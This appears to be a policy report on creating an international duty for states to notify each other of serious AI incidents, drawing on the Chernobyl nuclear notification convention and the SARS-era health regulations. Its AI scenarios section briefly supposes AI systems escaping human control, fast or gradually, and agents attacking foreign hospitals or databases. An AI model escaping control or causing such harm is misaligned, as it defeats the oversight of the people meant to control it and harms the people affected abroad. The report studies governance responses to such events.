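# Obliging states to report serious AI incidents to one another: lessons from the nuclear and health notification rules

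## Why states agree to warn each other of accidents

International notification duties require a state to warn other states, or an international body, when a dangerous event on its territory could harm people beyond its borders. Two such duties bind many states. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention) covers releases of radioactive material, and the International Health Regulations (IHR) cover outbreaks of disease and other health emergencies. No comparable duty yet exists for serious accidents with artificial intelligence. Each existing duty took its present form after a government disclosed a disaster late, and the details of those two delays explain much about the rules that followed.

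### Chernobyl and the nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of Saturday, 26 April 1986, during a test of its electrical equipment. *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, puts the alarm at the local fire station at 01:25 and the one at army headquarters at 03:12. The energy minister heard of the accident at about the same time, but the description he received suggested a small defect. A government commission arrived that evening. It was Sunday morning before a general with measuring equipment established that the reactor's graphite was burning and giving off enormous amounts of radiation. The news reached Moscow shortly afterwards.

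By then the authorities at the scene had already decided to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant. They made the decision late on Saturday, announced it at 11:00 on Sunday and emptied the town in about two and a half hours that afternoon (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022), but they still told no other government.

News of the Chernobyl accident came out through Sweden. Between 7:00 and 7:30 on Monday morning, an employee's shoes set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear power plant north of Stockholm. The managers suspected their own reactors. After about an hour they raised the alert level and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometers away, according to the sociologist Rolf Lidskog in the Kyiv Post. Around lunchtime Christer Persson, a meteorologist at Sweden's weather institute, heard the reports and ran a model that traces air back along its path. The result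 pointed to the southwestern Soviet Union. Persson told the Kyiv Post forty years later that the radiation protection institute's phone lines were jammed and that he finally got through by fax. A defense researcher concluded the same day that the material came from a power plant, not a weapons test.

Sweden now knew roughly what had happened and where, and asked Moscow about it. Schmemann reported in the New York Times that day, in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*, that a Swedish diplomat had telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for atomic energy and electric power, and all three had said they had no explanation. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, more than 67 hours after the fire alarm, a newsreader on Soviet television read out a four-sentence statement. It announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, measures were under way, the victims were receiving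 aid, and the government had set up a commission. The statement left out when the accident had happened, how much radioactive material had escaped and where it was going.

It is still not entirely clear how much of this was concealment and how much was ignorance. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, insisted on 14 May that his government had passed on reliable data as soon as it had them. A deputy director of the institute that designed the reactor undercut this claim by telling reporters that the investigating commission had been at work on the day of the accident (Associated Press, *Inquiry Set Up on Day of Blast, Soviet Declares*, Los Angeles Times). A Soviet diplomat told the US Congress that Moscow had wanted to know the extent of the damage before it announced anything (Greenwald, 1986, *Deadly Meltdown*). This third explanation is perhaps the most instructive, because a government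 acting in good faith could also offer it.

Iodine is the clearest example of what the neighbors could have done with the lost time. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer, and a dose of ordinary iodine blocks it by filling the gland first. The review article *Pediatric Exposures to Ionizing Radiation* says that people should take the dose before exposure or right after it, and that it protects considerably better within the first three or four hours. Three days after the explosion, Poland ordered its pharmacies to prepare and hand out iodine. The campaign eventually reached 95% of Polish children, and it cut the projected thyroid dose by nearly 40% for people who took iodine within a day of the order, according to the estimate in *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*. With a warning on the Saturday, Poland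 could have started up to three days sooner.

Cows that graze on contaminated grass also pass the iodine into their milk, so farmers can protect children by keeping the herd indoors. Poland banned the sale of milk from grass-fed cows that week, and Sweden kept cows in the affected areas off pasture through May and June. Rain had fallen over parts of Sweden on Sunday, 27 April, a day after the explosion and a day before the alarm at Forsmark. A prompt warning would have given Swedish farmers and officials that day to prepare.

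The harm is easy to overstate, though. Outside the Soviet Union the highest doses were 1 or 2 millisieverts, in a few parts of Europe, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, a later review of the accident's effects. That is about a year's natural background radiation or less. Sweden, which received more fallout than any other country outside the Soviet Union, never handed out iodine. Some losses would have happened even with a warning. Sweden discarded three quarters of its reindeer meat in 1986, for example, because reindeer eat lichen, which accumulates radioactive cesium.

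Much of the damage abroad came from decisions that officials made under pressure and with little information. Some governments banned food that carried only trivial doses of radiation. Others advised people to wash their vegetables, and people stopped buying them altogether. Better information from Moscow would have helped, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes a large share of the confusion to governments' differing criteria for when to intervene, which no Soviet notice could have settled.

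The Soviet Union's silence about the Chernobyl accident did it more political harm than the accident itself. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, argued that international law already obliged governments to inform others promptly of incidents with cross-border implications. Birgitta Dahl, the Swedish energy minister, made much the same complaint before the Soviet Union had admitted anything. In a speech denying a cover-up, Gorbachev also proposed an international regime for nuclear safety and a special conference in Vienna.

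The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted the Early Notification Convention in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October. The preamble of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) gives its purpose as getting information to other states early enough to minimize the radiological consequences across borders. A state must "forthwith notify" the states that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, which administers the convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 132 states and four international organizations as parties.

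### SARS and the health regulations

The first known patient with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, fell ill in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Guangdong's government informed Beijing on 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010). Two days later the outside world heard of the outbreak from ProMED-mail, a non-governmental electronic reporting system. On 11 February the Chinese health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) of 305 cases and five deaths.

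The first report to WHO came 87 days after the first known case, and 84 of those days passed before the province told the capital. Doctors could identify the first case only in hindsight, so not all of that time counts as delay. Still, a rule that binds only the central government would have applied only to the last three days. In *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), a report to member states, WHO's secretariat wrote that some governments had trouble getting information from their own states and provinces.

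The worse concealment came after the first report. On 14 February the ministry assured WHO that the outbreak was coming under control. A week later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel while already ill and infected 15 other guests, who carried the disease to Viet Nam, Singapore and Canada. On 11 March the head of WHO complained about the lack of information from Guangdong, and on 17 March China again insisted that the outbreak was "well under control". WHO's investigators did not get into the province until 3 April. Five days later Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon, revealed to Time magazine that Beijing was underreporting its cases. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and published a count of confirmed cases nine times the previous day's.

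SARS provides better evidence than Chernobyl that a warning is worth having. On 15 March, WHO issued emergency travel recommendations that told health authorities, doctors and travelers what to look for. The largest and most severe outbreaks were in Viet Nam, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, which had cases before that date. WHO found that all the places whose first cases arrived later, except some Chinese provinces, either prevented further transmission or kept it very low. The comparison is rough, since the places differed in other ways too, but a warning plainly helps a hospital isolate patients before they infect its staff. *The legacies of SARS* (Mackenzie and Merianos, 2013) reports that the disease reached 26 countries, caused at least 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, and cost roughly US$40 billion.

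The health regulations then in force dated from 1969. The Transparency Policy Project notes that they had a narrow scope and relied on the affected country to report. They did not cover previously unknown diseases. WHO's member states had called for a revision in 1995, but the negotiators lacked urgency until the SARS outbreak.

WHO's member states adopted the revised IHR in May 2005, and the rules took effect on 15 June 2007. The rules, which WHO administers, are meant to prevent and control the international spread of disease without unnecessarily interfering with travel and trade. A state must notify WHO of any event that may amount to an international health emergency, whatever its cause. WHO may also act on reports from elsewhere, such as the ProMED-mail message of 2003, and send the government a verification request, which is a demand that it confirm or deny them. WHO's *International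 Health Regulations* page lists 196 states parties, and Palestine became the 197th in December 2025. Amendments from 2024 now apply to most of them.

### AI incidents and who reports to whom

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes serious harm or creates a serious danger of it. This includes both a person using a model to attack a power grid and a model doing damage that nobody asked for. A notification is a formal message from one state to other states, or to an international body, that a reportable event has or may have happened. The definition includes possible events because a state that waits for certainty will often wait as long as Moscow did after the Chernobyl accident.

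Incident reporting can refer to a company's duty to report to its own government or a government's duty to report to other governments. Most existing AI rules are of the first kind, including the reporting requirements for AI developers in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. This report is about duties between states, like those in the nuclear and health rules.

A company's report to its own regulator does not by itself warn anyone abroad. If a company's AI agent broke into a health database in another country, the company could report the breach to its regulator at home, and the other country's government might still hear nothing for months. But a duty on states to warn each other is of little use if the company has not told the government that owes the warning. Similarly, Beijing could not have passed on in December what Guangdong did not tell it until February.

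### Three scenarios

How useful a warning would be depends on what goes wrong, and three scenarios cover much of what worries people about advanced AI.

In a fast loss of control, AI systems escape human control within hours to weeks. A state would have an event to report, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl, and a warning would be most useful in the first hours.

In a gradual loss of control, human control over AI erodes over years without one decisive event. Because the harm is continuing and has no clear start or end, there may be no day on which any government has an incident to report.

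In a multipolar AI conflict, several states or groups with powerful AI systems clash, or their systems do. A government that must warn another state of an accident may then see that state as an enemy.

### What a notification duty has to settle

Negotiators have to choose the legal form first, because it determines which states the duty binds and how firmly. They could write a treaty like the Early Notification Convention, adopt regulations through an international body, as WHO's members did, or settle for a political arrangement between two governments, such as the AI incident channel that, according to Axios, the United States announced after its September 2026 summit with China.

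The trigger is the written test for whether a state must report an event. If the threshold is high, a government can keep quiet about a near miss, meaning an event that did little or no harm but exposed a failure that could have done much more. But a low threshold could leave the recipients with more reports than they can handle.

The trigger for the duty to report affects the deadline and the content of the notice. If states must report on suspicion alone, the first message can contain very little, and the rules have to provide for later updates. Requiring confirmed harm allows a fuller first message but delays it.

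The drafters also need a route for warnings to pass from a company to a national focal point (an office that sends and receives notifications at all hours), and from there to foreign governments, directly or through an international body.

The Soviet Union in 1986 and China in 2003 both had reasons to stay silent, and outsiders exposed them. A duty to report AI incidents needs to address what happens when a government does not report and what it gains if it does.

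## Choosing the legal form of the duty

A treaty, a set of regulations and a political arrangement differ in how soon they take effect and in what other states can do when a government fails to report an incident. General international law also contains a duty to warn, which applies even to states that have not signed any agreement.

### A treaty for the states that join

The Early Notification Convention is an ordinary treaty, so it binds only the states that consent to it. Government experts drafted it in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August 1986, less than four months after the Chernobyl accident. They could draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in January 1985 on what states should report when radioactive material might cross a border. The Soviet Union had not followed those guidelines in April 1986.

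The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. A government that signs a treaty is usually not bound until it ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament, but this convention also let states bind themselves by signature alone. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on 26 September 1986, the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force a month later.

Most other states took longer. About fifty signed on the first day, according to the Dutch government's list of parties to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, but fifteen months after its adoption the convention bound fewer than twenty states. The Soviet Union ratified within three months, the United States after two years and Britain after more than three. Zimbabwe, another first-day signatory, ratified in 2021, and Sudan and Afghanistan still have not ratified.

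A low threshold for entry into force lets willing states begin at once. This worked well for the 1986 nuclear notification convention because the Soviet Union, whose silence about Chernobyl had prompted it, joined early. An AI convention with a low threshold could enter into force without the United States or China, but it would then not cover most of the companies that build the most capable models.

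Under the convention's dispute clause, if two states cannot settle a disagreement within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out when it joins, and 36 states on the Dutch list have rejected both procedures. They include the United States, China, France and Russia, the four countries with the most reactors. Britain is the only nuclear-armed state that accepts the clause. Most of the big nuclear powers therefore have a legal duty to warn, but no court can rule on a breach unless they agree to the case.

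The treaty also leaves out accidents with nuclear weapons. India called this a serious defect but ratified anyway, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had publicly promised to report such accidents voluntarily. Negotiators on AI may well end up with a similar mixture of legal duties and voluntary promises, since governments are unlikely to accept a binding duty to report accidents with military systems.

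### Regulations for every state that does not object

Unlike a conventional treaty, which binds only the states that join it, the International Health Regulations bind WHO members by default. WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, in which all member states sit, to adopt regulations on certain health matters. These bind every member that does not reject them or file a reservation before a deadline. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, contrasts this with WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which states have to ratify.

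The 2024 amendments, which among other things created a new highest level of alert, show how the procedure works. The assembly adopted them on 1 June 2024. WHO's director-general formally notified the member states on 19 September, and they had ten months to object. The amendments became binding on more than 180 states on 19 September 2025. The nuclear convention took about as long to gain its first twenty parties. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the health rules, because those states had already accepted an earlier version and were only updating it.

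Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Rejecting an amendment does not release a state from the older text, so the eleven are still bound by the earlier version of the regulations, including its duty to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks. The main drawback is confusion, since two versions now apply at once. WHO could, for example, declare an emergency at the new highest level, which the eleven have not accepted.

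Seven of the eleven states that rejected the amendments did so because their parliaments had to approve them first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once that has happened. The German Federal Ministry of Health, for example, explains in *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* that the German constitution requires an act of parliament before the amendments can bind the country. WHO's members had made this problem worse in 2022 by cutting the time for objecting to future amendments from 18 months to ten, which gives parliaments little time to act.

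In Australia, by contrast, an election interrupted a parliamentary committee's review of the amendments. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the committee received the matter again on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for objecting, and held its public hearing in October. By then the amendments had been in force for a month. Treating silence as consent brings amendments into force quickly, but a legislature may still be reviewing them after the state can no longer object.

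The United States objected to the amendments for political reasons. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), it argued that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns, and noted that they would have become binding even though the United States was leaving the organization. The lockdown claim is wrong, because the regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice, but it shows how easily opponents can present an opt-out rule as a foreign body legislating for the country.

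The opt-out procedure also did not speed up the negotiations. The United States itself opened them in January 2022 with a package of proposals, and other states added theirs until there were more than 300. The resulting amendments took effect three years and eight months after the first submission. The nuclear negotiations produced an adopted text five months after the accident.

A more basic obstacle for AI is that only an organization whose founding treaty grants the power can adopt regulations that bind states unless they opt out. WHO has this power only for health, and no AI body has a similar one. States would first have to create such a body by treaty, with signatures and ratifications, so the opt-out method cannot be the first step. It could later help keep technical parts of a treaty, such as the trigger, up to date.

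### The duty to warn in general international law

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania should have warned approaching ships. The court reasoned that Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It also reasoned that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

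The Corfu Channel ruling carries over naturally to some AI incidents. If an AI agent attacks foreign hospitals from a data center, the danger comes from the territory of a state that may not have created it, as in that case. But the duty to warn depends on what the state knew. Albania could see the channel from the shore, whereas a government usually cannot see what is running in a private data center. A state that tests advanced models, or requires companies to report to it, would find it hard to plead ignorance, while one that chooses not to look might owe no warning.

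Some lawyers try to close this gap with a wider duty of due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent harm to other countries. According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, international law "arguably" requires such care from states that allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. Luo (2026) proposes that states meet any such duty by regulating cloud and computing providers, which can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access. A provider's obligations would grow with the severity of the possible harm and with its knowledge and control. If states adopted this proposal, governments would learn of more incidents and could less easily claim ignorance.

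The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out a more specific duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. A state must notify "without delay" any other state likely to be affected by an emergency, and give it the relevant information available. The articles' scope suits AI development because they apply to lawful activities, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster.

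But the articles cover only harm that crosses the border through an activity's "physical consequences". The commission had in mind harm such as polluted rivers and industrial accidents. If an AI system shut down a neighboring country's power grid, lawyers could dispute whether a signal in a cable is a physical consequence. Stolen data or a manipulated election would almost certainly fall outside the articles. States have also never turned the articles into a treaty, so they have legal force only where they reflect existing international law.

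Even where a general duty to warn applies, it does not specify which office should receive the warning or within how many hours. After the Chernobyl accident, George Shultz argued that the Soviet Union had already been obliged to inform its neighbors. He had a reasonable legal case, but the obligation had not led Moscow to warn them. Enforcement is also slow. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay the United Kingdom compensation in 1949, and the two governments did not settle the claim until 1992. General international law may help a victim after an AI incident, but governments that want prompt warnings will have to create specific notification rules.

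In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and the lawyer Beatrice Walton argue that governments must urgently work to regulate AI through international law, given the warnings from technology companies' own leaders.

### What governments have agreed on AI so far

Apart from European Union rules, governments' agreements on AI incidents are political statements with no legal force. The nearest binding arrangement is the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, whose members run a 24-hour network of contact points. According to a Just Security article on the sexualized deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, the network is open only to parties to the convention and only for law enforcement.

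The most important of the political arrangements is a proposed one between the United States and China. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in New York that his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

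China agreed within the week. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, each government published its own statement announcing a bilateral communication channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both. The American statement refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference probably means little.

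Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, at a gala in New York, as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). EconoTimes added two days later that it would cover incidents involving each country's own models. This is narrower than the September idea and leaves a gap. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere. If one of them caused an accident on American servers, China would presumably owe the warning, but the United States would learn of the accident first.

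The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not name anyone to staff it, set a clear threshold for sending an alert or explain what would follow one. Bessent wanted warnings to be "prompt", a term that sets no deadline. The details may exist in private, but until the governments publish them, outsiders cannot tell whether either side has failed to send a warning it owed.

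More governments took part in two broader declarations. On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories want governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

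Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems essential.

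The Paris wording gets more cautious as it gets more specific. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between governments, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". However, the information to share includes "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover a near miss. That phrase is more ambitious than anything published about the US-China channel.

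Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which according to the UK Prime Minister's Office would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still only a proposal, and the word "compact" does not suggest a treaty. Its advantage is that the G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Declaration or appeared on the Call for Control's original list.

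### Starting with a convention or with a channel

Unlike the US-China channel, a binding convention would protect other countries. An AI system that escapes from an American or Chinese company could do damage in Brazil or Indonesia, and a warning shared only between Washington and Beijing would not help people there. A treaty also gives governments a reason to pass the domestic laws they need to make companies report to them.

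A treaty is also harder to abandon. The US-China channel came out of a friendly summit, and either government could stop answering it if relations worsened. Leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice and a waiting period. A government could still fail to comply, but it would find it harder to leave quietly.

Several proposals go beyond notification to a full international organization. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues for an intergovernmental AI organization with seats for experts and civil society, because a model trained in one country can be used in another within seconds. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, recommend a framework centered on the United Nations. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization, so it gives some idea of what Chinese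 experts would support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* describes a range of roles for the United Nations, from brokering agreements to serving as a starting point for enforceable legal instruments.

Such plans usually use a framework convention, in which states first agree on general duties and a regular meeting, then add detailed protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and then limiting specific chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not oblige states to warn each other of accidents. A short, separate treaty might suit a duty to notify better. The nuclear convention was quick to write partly because it dealt only with notification.

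The main arguments for starting with a channel are that it can be set up quickly and that the United States and China have to take part. The two countries went from proposal to agreement in under a week. An American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the current administration has just rejected amendments to health rules that the country had followed for years. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who have exchanged a few minor warnings will know whom to call and how to interpret the answer. They can also change a definition that works badly without reopening a treaty.

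A bilateral channel between the two powers can coexist with a wider convention. The preamble of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* notes the usefulness of bilateral arrangements. The two powers might treat their channel as sufficient and lose interest in a wider agreement, but this seems a smaller risk than having no channel while a hundred governments negotiate.

It may take a disaster to get a treaty. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The nuclear and health rules both followed crises. If the same holds for AI, the useful work now is to prepare a text, as the IAEA did with its 1985 guidelines. The United States and China could publish a trigger and a contact point for their channel, and the Paris signatories could adopt the same ones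 voluntarily. Such guidelines would probably have little effect on a government determined to hide an accident. But after an accident, negotiators could turn them into a binding convention within months, already knowing which parts had worked.

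## How the nuclear and health rules decide what must be reported

An agreement on AI incidents would need to define which incidents states must report. The Early Notification Convention defines its reportable events in one long sentence about radioactive material crossing a border. The IHR use a flowchart that has lists of diseases and four questions for everything else.

### The nuclear trigger

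Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an accident must meet four conditions before a state has to warn anyone.

The accident must involve one of six kinds of facility or activity: nuclear reactors "wherever located", other plants in the nuclear fuel cycle, waste facilities, the movement and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes in medicine, industry, farming and research, and radioisotopes that power spacecraft. A reactor on a submarine therefore counts, since the text makes no exception for military reactors. The duty covers a state's own facilities and those of people and companies under its jurisdiction or control, including facilities outside its territory.

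A state must report a nuclear accident only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape. A government whose engineers expect a release cannot wait for it to happen. But if a reactor core melts, the containment building holds, and every sign suggests it will keep holding, the state does not have to warn others.

The release must also have crossed a border, or be one that "may" cross one. This standard is lower because a possibility is enough.

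Finally, the release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention does not define this phrase or set a threshold for radiation dose, quantity of material or contamination in food. The better reading is that "could be" refers to what officials can foresee at the time. On the morning of the Chernobyl explosion, nobody could have ruled out a high dose in Sweden. But a state can also defend a reading based on the doses people actually receive. A government that wanted to keep quiet about another Chernobyl could argue that the low doses received abroad in 1986 had no safety significance.

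The state responsible for the accident decides for itself whether the accident qualifies, because Article 2 obliges that state to notify and the convention names nobody else to judge. The IAEA passes on the notices it receives but has no power under the convention to declare that a state owed one. Since most of the big nuclear powers have also opted out of the courts, their own view is usually final. A state can also misjudge an accident in good faith if the first reports from the site make it sound minor, as they did after the Chernobyl explosion.

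A numerical threshold would make a breach easier to prove, but it could also delay the warning. Engineers often cannot measure a release in the first hours, and a government could say it was waiting for the measurements. The drafters' vague phrase at least allows a state to report on a rough guess.

### Accidents that states may report voluntarily

Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that fall outside Article 1. This creates no duty, but it gives a government that wants to send a warning an agreed way to do so. The most important example is accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on the list of facilities and activities. The recognized nuclear-weapon states have promised to report such accidents, but because weapons are not on the list, these reports would be voluntary notices under Article 3.

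In practice, the IAEA has come to deal with more events than the treaty covers. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a number of events have fallen outside the convention's strict scope. The IAEA set up a 24-hour center that deals with any event that might have radiological consequences, whatever its cause. That includes sabotage, which a lawyer could argue is not an "accident".

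### Why a severity rating is not a trigger

News reports often describe nuclear accidents by their level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990. It includes numerical criteria, which the convention lacks.

INES has seven levels. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) classes Levels 1 to 3 as incidents and Levels 4 to 7 as accidents, and treats each level as roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Chernobyl is at Level 7, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is at Level 5. An event in which radiation kills one person is at Level 4.

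Raters look at the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the facility, and the failure of safety measures meant to prevent or limit an accident. The worst of these three results becomes the rating. The scale measures large releases by converting the material that escaped into an equivalent amount of radioactive iodine. A near miss can also get a rating, but no higher than Level 3.

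The main problem with making a rating such as Level 4 the trigger for an international warning is timing, because officials rate an event once they understand it. They can issue a provisional rating earlier, but according to the manual this will probably reflect what has happened so far, even if a much larger release is still possible. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident to Level 7 a month after the accident began. A neighboring state deciding whether to hand out iodine needs a forecast, and the convention requires one by using the words "likely" and "may."

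The scale also rates accidents that pose no danger to other countries. A worker's death from radiation inside a plant, for example, is a Level 4 accident. INES leaves out military activities and deliberate attacks.

Tying a legal duty to the rating could lead governments to rate incidents less honestly. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) warns that when companies treat ratings as a measure of performance, they face more pressure to justify lower ratings. A government would probably feel the same pressure if a rating one level higher meant alarming its neighbors. The guidance also recommends against delaying a report to include a rating.

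INES is a voluntary tool for explaining events to the public. Its manual encourages countries to share events at Level 2 or above, and any that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends ratings to the IAEA but does not require licensed plants to use the scale when classifying events or alerting outsiders, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

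### The health trigger

The older health regulations had come to cover only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised IHR cover any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains that this means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The state only has to decide whether an event might be such an emergency, and WHO's director-general decides whether it is.

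In the health rules, "disease" covers any illness, whatever its source, so the duty to report extends to poisons and radiation. By December 2011, WHO had posted on a secure website 24 events that the United States had reported. Half were linked to influenza, but the others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner (*Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*).

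Because this duty is so broad, states need some guidance on what to report. Annex 2 of the regulations provides it in a flowchart, reproduced in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, that sorts events into three groups.

A state must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of influenza in humans, even if there is only one case. Officials do not have to work through the questions used to assess other events.

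States must always assess certain other diseases but need not always report them. These include cholera, yellow fever, the pneumonic form of plague, West Nile fever and hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, as well as diseases of special concern in a particular country or region. The diseases that the old rules singled out are therefore no longer automatically reportable.

Officials must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease whose cause is unknown or new. COVID-19 was first detected as such a cluster. The earlier text already covered these clusters, so the amendment mostly makes the duty harder to overlook.

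For diseases and events in the last two groups, officials answer four questions:

- Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely enough to spread to other countries that the risk is significant?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions, in any combination, is "yes". If fewer than two are, it need not notify WHO yet, but should reassess the event when it learns more. If officials know too little to answer the questions, the amended regulations say that the state "should" keep WHO advised and consult it, where the previous wording was "may".

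Only two of the questions are about other countries, so a state must report an event that is both serious and unexpected even if nothing suggests it will cross a border.

### Running an outbreak through the questions

In May 2011 people in northern Germany began falling ill with a dangerous strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, later traced to sprouts. By July the outbreak had caused 3,816 cases and 54 deaths, and 845 patients had developed a complication that can destroy the kidneys, according to *Ten years of weekly epidemiological teleconference (EpiLag)*, an article on the weekly calls between German health authorities. Travelers returning from the region took the illness to 15 other countries.

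*E. coli* is on neither of the Annex 2 lists, so officials would have had to go through the questions. In the first days they would not have known the final numbers or the source. But a sudden cluster of patients with failing kidneys is both serious and unexpected, and those two answers are enough to require a notification.

The other questions would have taken longer to answer. The risk of international spread depended on whether travelers had eaten the same food and whether anyone had exported it, which officials could not know until they had identified the food. The risk of trade restrictions was easier to guess, since governments often block imports of a food they suspect. Under a test like the nuclear one, but not under Annex 2, Germany could have waited until it had some reason to expect cases abroad.

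The answers also depend on where an event happens. Lassa fever, one of the diseases that states must always assess, is common in parts of West Africa. When a laboratory confirmed a case imported from Togo in March 2016, Germany formally reported it to WHO the next day (*Control measures following a case of imported Lassa fever from Togo*). In a country where the disease is common, a single case might not be unusual or likely to alarm trading partners.

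### Whether officials reach the same answer

All four questions call for judgment, and WHO paid for a study of whether officials in different countries would answer them alike. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten short descriptions of fictitious events to 193 national focal points, and 142 replied. Respondents answered the four questions for each event and said whether WHO should be notified. Seven public health experts did the same, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

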